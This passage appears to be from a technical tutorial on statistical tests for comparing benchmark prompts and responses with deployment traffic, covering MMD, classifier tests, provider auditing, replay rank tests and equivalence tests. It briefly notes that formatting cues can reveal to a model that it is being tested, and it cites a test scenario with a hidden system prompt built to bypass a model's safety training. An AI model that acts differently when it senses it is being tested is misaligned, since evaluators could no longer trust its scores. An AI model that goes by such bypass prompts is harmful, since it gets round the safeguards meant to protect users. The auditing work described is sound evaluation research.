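The number of pairs of prompts grows with the square of the sample size. With 1,000 prompts a side there are about two million pairs, which a laptop can handle easily, but with 100,000 a side there are 20 billion. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) approximates the kernel to reduce the computation. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) avoids shuffling, which makes the test hundreds of times faster but reduces its power by a factor of about √2.

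### The classifier test

An evaluator can also train a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from deployment prompts. If both sets come from one distribution, no classifier can beat guessing on new prompts. In the procedure Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe, the evaluator labels each prompt by its source, shuffles the prompts, splits them into a training set and a held-out set, trains the classifier on the first and measures its accuracy on the second. The classifier can be anything from a logistic regression on embeddings to a language model that reads the prompts.

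Under the null hypothesis, the classifier has a ½ chance of guessing the source of each held-out prompt correctly. With N held-out prompts, half from each source, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability ½, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 / (2√N). If the evaluator has 500 prompts from each source and trains the classifier on half of them, 500 remain for testing. The classifier must then get at least 269 right, or 53.8%, for a p-value below 0.05.

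Putting more prompts in the training set makes a better classifier but leaves fewer for the test. Kaur notes that designers produce many benchmark prompts from a modest number of templates. If prompts from one template fall on both sides of the split, the classifier can recognise the template, and the held-out prompts are not independent evidence. All prompts from one template should therefore go on the same side.

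**A lower limit on the distance.** A classifier's accuracy says something about the size of a difference as well as its existence. Let A be the set of prompts that the classifier labels "benchmark". It is right on a share P_B(A) of benchmark prompts and on a share 1 − P_D(A) of deployment prompts. Balanced accuracy, a, is the average of the two:

a = ½ [P_B(A) + 1 − P_D(A)]

Rearranging gives

2a − 1 = P_B(A) − P_D(A)

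The right-hand side is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to a prompt being in A. Total variation distance is the largest such difference over all sets of prompts, so it is at least 2a − 1.

Suppose the classifier in the five-category example receives only each prompt's category. It does best by labeling coding prompts "benchmark", writing and advice prompts "deployment", and the rest at random. It is then right on 56% of benchmark prompts and 69% of deployment prompts, so its balanced accuracy, a, is 62.5%. This makes 2a − 1 equal to 0.25, the total variation distance between the category shares. A less accurate classifier would give a lower value.

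The derivation uses the classifier's true accuracy, which the held-out accuracy only estimates. If the classifier labels 60% of 500 held-out prompts correctly, the estimated lower limit on the distance is 0.20, but part of that could be sampling error. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the accuracy is about 56.4%, which supports a distance of at least 0.13. Mehri and colleagues' classifier told real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, which implies a distance of roughly 0.82 or more between real and simulated behaviour, even for the closest simulator.

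Accuracy has to be balanced because the two sets often differ in size. Kaur compared 9,089 real queries with benchmarks including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A classifier that called every prompt "real" would be right 94.6% of the time on the real queries and AdvBench combined, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) explains that ordinary classifiers favour the larger class because they minimise overall error, and recommends adjusting the classifier's cut-off to correct for this.

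If a classifier trained to tell the two sets of prompts apart has an accuracy close to 50%, the lower limit on the total variation distance is close to zero, but there is no upper limit. The distributions may be alike, or the classifier may be too simple or have had too little training data. Gretton and colleagues give an example in which no test could succeed. To adapt it to prompts, suppose a designer draws 250,000 real queries from a deployment and makes them into a benchmark. An evaluator then draws 500 prompts from the benchmark at random, with replacement, and compares them with 500 fresh queries. About 61% of the time, the 500 benchmark prompts include no repeats, and they are then statistically identical to a sample from the deployment. Yet if users almost never type the same thing twice, the total variation distance between the benchmark and the deployment is close to 1.

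That difference would be harmless, since the list would be an excellent benchmark. But the example proves that no method can guarantee finding every difference with a given number of prompts, so any claim about a test's power has to specify the kind of difference the test is meant to detect.

Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was in its predictions. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as one reason classifier tests lack power, along with the fact that data used to train the classifier can't be used in the test itself. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead of accuracy. This approximates a likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful kind when the two distributions are known.

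An evaluator can also use the classifier's probabilities to see how the two sets differ, by reading the prompts it most confidently assigned to the deployment and looking for what they have in common. With MMD, the evaluator can take any prompt's average similarity to the benchmark and subtract its average similarity to the deployment to see which set it resembles more.

### The effect of the embedding

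If two sets of prompts have the same distribution, their embeddings do too, so a significant difference between embeddings is evidence of a difference between prompts. But an embedding discards information, and a test on embeddings can't detect a difference in what it discards. Rabanser and colleagues note that it is trivial to construct a shift that disappears when many inputs map to the same output, though they suspect such shifts are rare unless somebody is trying to evade the test. Such shifts may not be so rare with text, since Mehri and colleagues' simulated users looked close to real ones in embeddings of the raw conversations.

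It might seem safest to use a very detailed embedding, but extra dimensions can reduce power. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, studied what happens to MMD as dimensions increase while the difference between the distributions stays the same. They kept the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, a measure of how easily an ideal test could tell two distributions apart. For two normal distributions with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, whose means are a distance δ apart, and with the bandwidth set by the median heuristic, they found

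MMD² ≈ δ² / [e σ² (d + 2)]

where e is about 2.718. Going from 10 dimensions to the 384 of the small embedding model that Kaur used would make MMD² about 32 times smaller. In their simulations, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic gave the highest power for normal distributions, but a larger bandwidth did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

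These results assume that the extra dimensions add only noise. Reddi and colleagues point out that Gretton and colleagues found that dimension only slightly affected power, in an experiment where the means differed in every dimension and so the total difference grew with dimension. Real embeddings probably fall somewhere in between, since a change of topic is likely to affect many dimensions at once. An evaluator can check the test's power by replacing a known fraction of real queries with benchmark prompts and counting how often the test rejects. Compressing the embeddings to a few dozen dimensions sometimes helps, but it can also remove the difference.

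### Trivial cues and harmless differences

A test can also reject because of a difference that doesn't matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used two-sample tests to judge how realistic computer-generated images were. On raw pixels, every test distinguished real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. When they ran the tests on features from a network trained on natural photographs instead, the results separated good generators from bad ones.

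A classifier may tell benchmark prompts from real queries by their formatting alone. A benchmark may end each question with "Answer:", list options from A to D, or use perfect punctuation, while real users leave stray spaces and typing errors. A classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy on such cues. That accuracy would still give a correct lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions, but the formatting differences might have no effect on the model's score.

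One remedy is to strip out templates and standardise spacing and punctuation in both sets, then run the test again. The evaluator should report both results, because formatting can change the model's response or reveal that it is being tested. The evaluator can check whether a cue affects the score by adding it to some prompts and removing it from others. Kim and colleagues did this for casual style in coding requests and found no significant effect.

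Rabanser and colleagues suggest a more general check, which is to get correct answers for the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new setting and measure how well the model does on them. If it does about as well as before, the shift is probably harmless for that model and task. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a supposedly random division into training and test images, their tests found a difference between the two groups. Much of it was in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training images. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but by their check the shift was harmless.

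### Comparisons of the tests

Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of shift detectors, using two sets of small images. They changed the images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. With 100 images from the changed set, the best combination of single-feature tests detected the change 47% of the time, the best version of MMD 43%, and the classifier test 21%. With 1,000 images, the rates rose to 70%, 61% and 51%.

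In experiments on images, single-feature tests with a Bonferroni correction surprised the researchers by doing as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The features that worked best were the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task, one probability for each class. MMD on raw pixels was among the weaker methods. When a change affected only 10% of the images, the single-feature tests detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. An evaluator should expect similar difficulty detecting a mismatch if only a small part of the deployment's traffic differs from the benchmark.

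It is unclear how far these rankings apply to prompts, and Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's earlier experiments included some text, and the classifier test did best on it. They tested whether articles from a machine learning conference came from different subfields, using a 1% cut-off. The classifier test detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of subfields, while MMD's success rate ranged from 88% to 100%. But articles are much longer than most prompts, and subfields have distinctive vocabularies.

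More recently, Seegmiller and Preum compared four measures of shift on real prompts from WildChat, with 1,000 prompts in each set and random splits of the same data as a baseline. MAUVE distinguished real shifts from random splits most clearly. It is a distance rather than a test, but the permutation procedure would give it a p-value.

To see whether the shifts mattered, Seegmiller and Preum also fine-tuned models on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. They compared the responses with those of models whose fine-tuning data included the test setting. The models trained without it lost 73% of the comparisons on average across settings, and 88% when the settings were different user groups. The experiment concerns training data rather than benchmarks. The models were also small (7 to 14 billion parameters), so the figures may not apply to the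 strongest current models.

### Choosing a test

The evaluator should choose a test based on how the result will be used. If the plan is to reweight the benchmark by category, the test should compare those categories. If nobody knows how the sets might differ, MMD or a classifier is more suitable, and the image results suggest MMD when there are only 100 or so prompts. The evaluator should pick the main test before looking at the data, or apply a Bonferroni correction across all the tests, because reporting the smallest of several p-values leads to too many false rejections.

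When no single benchmark matches a deployment, a mixture of several might. Chau and colleagues offer a test whose null hypothesis is that one distribution is a mixture of a given set of others. It estimates the best mixing weights on part of the data and runs a kernel test on the rest. They warn that a fixed half-and-half split can cause too many false rejections because errors in the estimated weights look like real differences, so the split has to adapt to the sample size. An evaluator who wants to show that two sets match, rather than that they differ, needs an equivalence test such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026).

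| Purpose | Suitable test | What a rejection supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the mix of known categories | Chi-squared | The shares differ, and each category's contribution shows where | Misses differences within categories |
| Compare length or another single number | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, with Bonferroni if there are several | That feature differs | Misses differences in how features combine |
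| Look for any difference, with few prompts | MMD on embeddings, with permutation | The embeddings differ in some way | Can lose power in high dimensions, and its size is hard to interpret |
| Find how large a difference is and which prompts cause it | Classifier test | Total variation distance is at least 2a − 1 | Needs more data, and trivial cues can drive it |
| Rank several periods or user groups by distance | MAUVE, with random splits as a baseline | With permutation, the embeddings differ | Gives no p-value by itself |
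| Check whether a mixture of benchmarks could match | Chau and colleagues' mixture test | No mixture of them matches | Estimating the weights uses up data |
| Show that two sets match closely enough | Equivalence test | The difference is below a stated margin | The evaluator must justify the margin |

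## What do responses add to a test on prompts?

The tests described so far compare prompts, but the null hypothesis H₀ covers pairs of prompt and response. Deployment logs usually contain both, so an evaluator can test the pairs instead. How much this helps depends on whether the model responds to a given prompt the same way in the benchmark and in deployment.

### Splitting the joint difference

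Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy, separates the contribution of the prompts from that of the responses. Between the deployment and the benchmark, it is the average of log[p_D(x, y) / p_B(x, y)] over the deployment's pairs. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) in each setting, the logarithm is a sum:

log[p_D(x, y) / p_B(x, y)] = log[p_D(x) / p_B(x)] + log[p_D(y|x) / p_B(y|x)]

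Averaging over the deployment's pairs gives the chain rule for relative entropy:

KL(P_D ‖ P_B) = KL(p_D(x) ‖ p_B(x)) + E_D[KL(p_D(y|x) ‖ p_B(y|x))]

where E_D is the average over the deployment's prompts. In words, the joint difference is the prompt shift plus the average response shift. Neither can be negative, so one can't cancel the other. Here p_B(y|x) describes how the model would respond to x in the benchmark's harness, which makes sense even if x isn't in the benchmark.

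Suppose the evaluator records each pair in the five-category example as a category and a pass or fail. The prompt shift is 0.217, using natural logarithms. If the deployment's system prompt also lowers the pass rate on advice from 50% to 40%, the response shift is 0.020 for advice prompts and zero for the rest. Advice makes up 23% of the deployment, so the response shift averages 0.0046 over all prompts. This is only 2% of the total divergence, but it accounts for 2.3 points of the 9.3-point drop in score from benchmark to deployment. A test on pairs would respond almost entirely to the prompt shift and could easily miss a response shift that matters.

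The split also depends on how much of each prompt the evaluator records. If coding questions are harder in deployment than in the benchmark, the pass rate on coding will be lower there. An evaluator who records only categories will then see an apparent response shift, even if the model responds to any given question as it did before. To isolate a true response shift, the evaluator has to compare responses to the same prompt.

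### The same model in the same harness

If the same model runs in the same harness in both settings, p(y|x) is the same, so the average response shift is zero. The joint distributions are then exactly as far apart as the prompt distributions. In principle the responses add nothing, because anyone who has the prompts could generate the responses.

In practice, responses can still add power, because a real test works on a summary of the prompts. Suppose the evaluator has 100 coding prompts from each setting, and the deployment prompts are harder. A test on category labels can't detect this. But if the model passes 90 of the benchmark prompts and 70 of the deployment prompts, a chi-squared test on passes and fails gives a statistic of 12.5 and a p-value of 0.0004. Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments support this, since the outputs of a classifier trained for the task were the most useful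 features for detecting shifts.

Responses focus the test on differences between prompts that affect what the model does. Because responses vary at random, adding them can reduce the test's power to detect differences that don't affect the responses. This loss is often acceptable, since such differences don't affect the benchmark score either.

### Hidden context

Responses can also show what the visible prompt does not. Write c for the harness and anything else hidden that shapes the response, such as memory of earlier conversations or the model version. Then

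p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|x, c)

with the sum running over the possible hidden contexts. If a deployed assistant remembers that a user has a nut allergy, it may answer "What should I cook tonight?" differently from the same model in a bare test harness.

Hidden context is common in commercial services. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. It compared the number of input tokens (words or pieces of words) the provider reported with the number expected from the text sent. On 44% of the endpoints, the input differed from the model's official template, and some providers had inserted their own system prompt.

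### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for response shift in *Model Equality Testing*, and several later methods build on it. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, serve the model they advertise. A provider might quantise the model (store its weights less precisely) to save money, or might watermark or fine-tune it without telling users. Their results describe the models and providers of 2024 and are now out of date, but the method is still useful.

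The auditor chooses a prompt distribution π and sends prompts from it both to a trusted copy of the model, P, and to the provider's service, Q. The hypotheses are

H₀: π(x) P(y|x) = π(x) Q(y|x)

H₁: π(x) P(y|x) ≠ π(x) Q(y|x)

Because π appears on both sides, there is no prompt shift by design, and any difference must lie in the responses. Gao and colleagues measure it with MMD, using a kernel on pairs:

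k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1{x = x′} × h(y, y′)

The factor 1{x = x′} is 1 if the two prompts are identical and 0 otherwise, so the test compares responses prompt by prompt and adds up the differences. The factor h(y, y′) is the number of positions at which the two responses have the same token. If every word is a token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match at three of four positions, and their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ, is 1.

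This similarity compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can't distinguish a model that answers "yes, sir" or "no, madam" with equal probability from one that answers "yes, madam" or "no, sir". Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect any difference tend to need far more data. One such kernel counts two responses as similar only if they are identical, so it doesn't help when no response occurs twice.

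**Simulations.** To measure the test's power, they applied it to changes they had made themselves. The prompts were sets of 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, and the model continued each one for up to 50 tokens. With 250 responses from each side, an average of 10 per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across three degrees of quantisation and a watermark. The test had little power against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It was very sensitive to temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and detected the difference at least 97% of the time when one side used 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Power increased with the number of prompts when each had 10 responses.

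Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine providers, which served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31.

A flagged endpoint wasn't necessarily worse. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems with its original 32-bit weights. Fireworks' flagged version solved 68%, while Groq's solved 26%.

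### Later tests and their null hypotheses

Agents often return only a tool call, with no text to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore test which tool a model chooses. They give it 20 situations, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and record its choice 50 times in each. Their kernel counts two choices as similar only if both the situation and the tool match, and the permutation procedure shuffles labels only within a situation. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among their 36 models and never found a difference between a model and itself.

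They also tested five models after changing only the system prompt, in three ways. Gao and colleagues' test rejected in 10 of the 15 cases, including three where the new system prompt was a single space, and the tool-choice test rejected in one. Wang and colleagues count all these rejections as false alarms, because the weights were the same and they wanted to identify the model. An evaluator comparing a benchmark with a deployment should count them as real response shifts, because the system prompt is part of the harness. Gao and colleagues' test on text is therefore more suitable for this purpose, although the single-space result suggests that some of the differences it finds will be trivial.

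Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, show that a test can lose power when it has to ignore such differences. They wanted to catch providers who secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, without accusing those who merely use unusual settings. Their null hypothesis therefore allows a range of temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. When they calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test to that broad null hypothesis, it had no power to detect a provider that substituted another model on 10% of 200 requests. Their own test first adjusts for temperature and then counts the responses that are still very unlikely under the advertised model. Its power against the main substitutes ranged from 33% to 100%. An evaluator who tests whether one particular harness reproduces the deployment has a much narrower null hypothesis and so avoids this loss of power.

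### Comparing pairs when no prompts are shared

Gao and colleagues' kernel works because the auditor sends the same prompts to both sides. A benchmark and a deployment log may share no prompts, in which case every comparison between them scores zero, however similar the questions and answers are. If no prompt repeats within either set, the comparisons within each set are zero too. MMD² is then zero with the true labels and after every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1. If prompts repeat within each set, MMD² will usually be positive, but only because the two sets contain different prompts, and the test may reject even when the model responds identically in both settings.

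The remedy is to replace the requirement of identical prompts with a measure of how similar they are. This gives a product kernel:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k_X(x, x′) × k_Y(y, y′)

Two pairs count as similar only if their prompts are similar and their responses are too. If both factors are Gaussian kernels on embeddings, the product is

exp(−‖u − u′‖² / 2σ² − ‖w − w′‖² / 2τ²)

where u and u′ are the prompt embeddings, w and w′ the response embeddings, and σ and τ the bandwidths. This is itself a Gaussian kernel on the combined embedding, once the evaluator has rescaled each part by its bandwidth. The MMD is therefore zero only if the embedded pairs have the same joint distribution. The permutation procedure works as before, provided each response stays with its prompt.

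If the test added the prompt and response kernels instead of multiplying them, it would ignore which response goes with which prompt, because MMD² would be the MMD² for prompts plus the MMD² for responses. Suppose half the prompts in each setting are harmful, and the model refuses exactly the harmful ones in the benchmark but exactly the harmless ones in deployment. The prompts have the same distribution in both settings, and so do the responses, so adding the kernels gives an MMD² of 0. Multiplying them gives an MMD² of 1 if each kernel scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

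A test with the product kernel compares joint distributions, so a prompt shift, a response shift or both may cause a rejection. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out that a test of equal joint distributions can't be used to test whether conditional distributions are equal when the input distributions differ. In the five-category example, with kernels that match on category and on pass or fail, the prompt shift alone gives an MMD² of 0.0693. Adding the system prompt that lowers the pass rate on advice raises it only to 0.0704.

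### Why logs alone can't isolate a response shift

An evaluator might hope to separate the two shifts with a better analysis of the logs. Let x be the prompt, y the response, and z the setting each pair came from. If there is no response shift, z carries no further information about y once x is known. In other words, y and z are conditionally independent given x. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* sets out how testing for this independence relates to conditional two-sample testing.

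When the same prompts appear in both settings, the evaluator can easily test conditional independence by shuffling the setting labels among the responses to each prompt. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that this is valid. But if every prompt occurs only once, the evaluator can't use this test, because each prompt has only one response.

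*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no other method solves the problem in general. Suppose x is continuous, as an embedding approximately is, and a test keeps its false rejection rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds. Then its power is at most 5% against every continuous alternative, however large the sample, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Tests on prompts alone don't face this obstacle, because the permutation procedure is valid for any distribution and still detects many differences.

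The proof starts from data in which conditional independence fails and constructs an almost indistinguishable distribution in which it holds, by hiding the missing information in the far decimal places of the conditioning variable. Something similar could happen with prompts. Suppose the deployed model gives shorter answers than it did on the benchmark. The deployment's system prompt may include an instruction to be brief, which would be a response shift. Or the model may give shorter answers in any harness to prompts with some small feature, perhaps a missing full stop, that real users' prompts share and the benchmark's lack. That would be only a prompt shift. If each prompt is seen once, we can't use the logs to rule out every explanation of this kind.

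Strictly speaking, text is discrete, but Kim, Neykov and colleagues show that the difficulty remains if repeats are rare enough. For n pairs, a test that is valid at level α for all discrete prompt distributions has

power ≤ αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1) / J

where J is any whole number of at least n(n − 1) and ρ is the probability that J random prompts are all different. Take 100 pairs whose prompts come evenly from 100 trillion possibilities, and let J be a million. Then ρ is about 0.995, and a test at the 5% level has power of at most 6.5%. Real prompts are less evenly spread, since greetings and other short messages recur. A test can have power on those, but it would reveal little about the long, particular questions that make up much of a model's work.

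Assumptions can make the problem solvable. If similar prompts get similar responses, the evaluator can group similar prompts and shuffle within each group. That assumption is risky for language models, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. Another approach reweights the deployment's pairs so that their prompts have the benchmark's distribution, and compares the pairs directly. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* assumes that the same prompts are possible in both settings when it uses this approach. If a classifier can tell the two sets of prompts apart almost perfectly, there is very little overlap to work with.

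*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies why a popular kernel test of conditional independence often fails. Errors in estimating how the outcome depends on the conditioning variable cause false rejections. A well-chosen kernel on the conditioning variable is necessary for power but also tends to increase false rejections.

### Regenerating the responses

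An evaluator who can run the model has a much better option. Shah and Peters mention that conditional independence is testable when one of the conditional distributions is known. The evaluator has no formula for p_B(y|x), but can draw from it at will by sending x through the test harness again. Few researchers can sample repeatedly like this. A doctor, for example, can't treat the same patient a hundred times from the same starting point.

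The evaluator can therefore use replay, which means taking a real conversation up to a user message and generating the next response again. The visible prompt x is then the whole conversation up to that point. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, devised a test for checking API providers that suits this design:

1. Draw a random sample of logged conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and set aside the response that the deployed model gave.
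2. Send each shortened conversation through the test harness m times.
3. Score all m + 1 responses in the same way, for example by length, and find the rank of the deployed response.
4. Test whether the ranks are spread evenly across the sample of conversations.

If there is no response shift, the deployed response is simply one of m + 1 draws from the same distribution, and is equally likely to take any rank. In the version that Mei and colleagues use, the rank is

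r = [a + U(b + 1)] / (m + 1)

where a is the number of regenerated responses with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With 99 regenerated responses, of which 12 are shorter than the deployed one and three are equally long, r falls somewhere between 0.12 and 0.16. Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises test to measure how far the ranks depart from an even spread. If the deployment's system prompt asks for brief answers, the ranks for length will pile up near zero.

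This design avoids Shah and Peters' obstacle because each response has its own comparison group, generated from exactly the same visible prompt. Prompts don't have to repeat or resemble those in the benchmark. The test also stays valid when several prompts come from one user, because it compares responses within each prompt.

**Choosing a score.** A score detects only differences that affect it, so length will not reveal a change of tone. Of the five scores Zhu and colleagues tried, the most successful ranks each token in the response by its probability among the model's possible next tokens, then averages the logarithms of the ranks. With the same number of API calls, their test had more power than the MMD test in every scenario they tried, including one with a hidden system prompt designed to bypass the model's safety training. This score requires the model's token probabilities, which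 the evaluator of a closed model may not have. The evaluator could instead use length, refusal or a quality grade, with a Bonferroni correction if using several.

The number of prompts also matters. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, tests for a change in prompt or model by comparing the similarity of responses within and between two sets. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have affected the output, depending on the model. Combining evidence from many prompts, as the rank test does, can make up for how little each one reveals.

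Comparing deployed responses with regenerated ones is fair only if the conversations in the log were not selected by their responses. If the log keeps only answers that users rated highly, the deployed responses will differ from the regenerated ones even when the harness is identical. Answers that depend on the date or on a live web search may have changed since the original conversation, so the evaluator should restore the original information or leave those prompts out.

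The replayed prompts should come from the deployment, not the benchmark, because the chain rule averages the response shift over the deployment's prompts. For example, a filter that acts only on medical questions would not affect replies to a coding benchmark. An evaluator who can query the deployed service but not see its logs can still send benchmark prompts to both harnesses, as Gao and colleagues did, but could miss such a filter.

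After a rejection, the evaluator can look for the cause by changing one part of the test harness at a time. If adding the deployed system prompt evens out the ranks, the system prompt probably explains most of the shift. If not, the next candidates are memory, tools, filters and the model version.

### A two-stage procedure

When replay is possible, the evaluator can test prompts and responses separately:

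1. **Prompts.** Compare the benchmark's prompts with a random sample from the deployment, using a test chosen in advance and a cut-off of 0.025.
2. **Responses.** Replay a random sample of the deployment's prompts in the benchmark's harness and test the ranks of the deployed responses, also with a cut-off of 0.025.

The two cut-offs keep the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%. The evaluator should run the response test whatever the result for prompts, because it holds the prompts fixed and so remains valid when deployment prompts differ from the benchmark's. A rejection from the prompt test alone suggests a problem with the choice of benchmark prompts. If only the response test rejects, the result suggests a problem with the harness or the model version, which more realistic prompts would not fix. An outside researcher who has a public log but can't run the model has to use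 the product kernel, which can detect a joint difference but can't show whether it comes from the prompts or the responses.

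## When does a test show a match, and not just a lack of evidence?

An ordinary two-sample test may fail to reject because the evaluator has too few queries. If 40% of the benchmark's prompts are about coding and the evaluator has only five queries from the deployment, a test for a lower share of coding prompts can't reject at the 5% level. Even when none of the five is about coding, the p-value is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, so the benchmark would pass in a deployment where nobody asks about code.

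With very many queries, the test rejects even when the difference is too small to matter. Suppose 41% of the deployment's queries are about coding instead of 40%, and the extra point comes out of the other categories. The average score changes by at most 0.4 points, because the pass rates only range from 50% to 90%. But with 100,000 queries, the standard error of the coding share is about 0.16 points, so the test would almost certainly reject. No curated list has exactly the same mix as real traffic, so with enough queries nearly every benchmark fails. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* similarly points out that all statistical models are slightly wrong, so a test with a large enough sample will always reject them.

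### ThreadBench's pass rule

*ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure to reject the null hypothesis as a pass. The researchers collected 9,817 real Reddit threads to test whether language models can simulate such discussions realistically. They score each thread on 12 metrics, such as the depth of replies and the share of polite comments. For each metric, they compare 150 simulated threads with 150 real ones, using a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The metric passes if both p-values are at least 0.05. With two of the three language models they tried, their own simulator passed 58% to 100% of the metrics, depending on the subject of the threads. Two earlier simulators never passed more than 17%.

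Yu and colleagues write that a pass means the tests found too little evidence to distinguish the simulated threads from the real ones, and that it does not prove the distributions identical. They also prove that, as the samples grow, the chance of passing stays at 90% or more if the two distributions are the same but falls to zero if they differ at all. The pass rates therefore depend on the decision to use 150 threads.

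For example, in discussions of cameras, the share of neutral comments narrowly passed, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.20. Cliff's delta, the probability that a simulated thread scores higher than a real one minus the probability that it scores lower, had an absolute value of 0.124, compared with an average of about 0.054 between two random samples of real camera threads. If the delta had been the same with 200 threads on each side, the first p-value would have been about 0.03 and the metric would have failed. Yu and colleagues report Cliff's delta but don't use it in the pass rule. A developer can raise the pass rate under such a rule by collecting less data.

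### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the hypotheses. Let D be some measure of the difference between the benchmark and the deployment, and let θ be the margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The hypotheses are

H₀: D(P_B, P_D) ≥ θ

H₁: D(P_B, P_D) < θ

Rejecting the null hypothesis now supports a match to within the margin, and the test limits the chance of wrongly declaring a match, usually to 5%. With too few queries, the test rarely rejects the null hypothesis, so a lack of evidence no longer counts in the benchmark's favour. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

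The simplest test for a match compares mean scores. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. Let Δ be the mean score in deployment minus the mean score on the benchmark. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a margin θ, where a difference smaller than θ in either direction counts as a match. The evaluator then tests the hypotheses Δ ≤ −θ and Δ ≥ θ separately, and declares a match only if the data reject both.

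Suppose the evaluator treats the benchmark score of 78.2% as exact and uses a margin of three points. The evaluator draws 1,000 queries from a new deployment and finds that the model passes 77.4% of them. The estimate of Δ is −0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.32 points.

1. Against Δ ≤ −3, the estimate is (−0.8 + 3) / 1.32 = 1.66 standard errors above the limit, so the p-value is 0.048.
2. Against Δ ≥ 3, it is (3 + 0.8) / 1.32 = 2.87 standard errors below the limit, so the p-value is 0.002.

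Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator can say that the scores match to within three points. The evaluator doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. The true difference can't be both below −3 and above 3, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and the evaluator can wrongly declare a match only by rejecting that true hypothesis.

Equivalently, the evaluator can check whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely inside the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* recommends reporting this interval, which lets readers apply their own margin. The table compares the two kinds of test for four possible samples.

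| Deployment queries | Pass rate | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval for Δ (points) | Match within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77.5% | 0.81 | −5.56 to 4.16 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 0.55 | −2.98 to 1.38 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 77.4% | Below 0.001 | −1.02 to −0.58 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 71.2% | Below 0.001 | −9.36 to −4.64 | No |

With 200 queries, the true difference could easily be five points, even though the ordinary p-value of 0.81 might suggest excellent agreement. With 100,000 queries, the ordinary test and the equivalence test both reject their null hypotheses because the scores differ, but by too little to matter. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of queries the evaluator needs grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

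The same approach gives a stricter test for ThreadBench. By convention, a Cliff's delta below 0.147 is negligible. With 150 threads on each side, the estimated delta has to be below about 0.037 to show that the true delta is below 0.147. When GPT-5.4 mini simulated the camera discussions, ten metrics passed ThreadBench's rule. I estimate, using a normal approximation, that only six of those would pass the stricter test.

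An evaluator can also use an equivalence test on replayed conversations to show that the benchmark's harness reproduces the deployment's scores. Each conversation has one score for the deployed response and one for the regenerated response, and the test should use the differences within these pairs. If the two scores disagree on 10% of 500 conversations, the standard error of the mean difference is about 1.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points if the evaluator treated the two sets of scores as unrelated.

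### An upper limit on MMD

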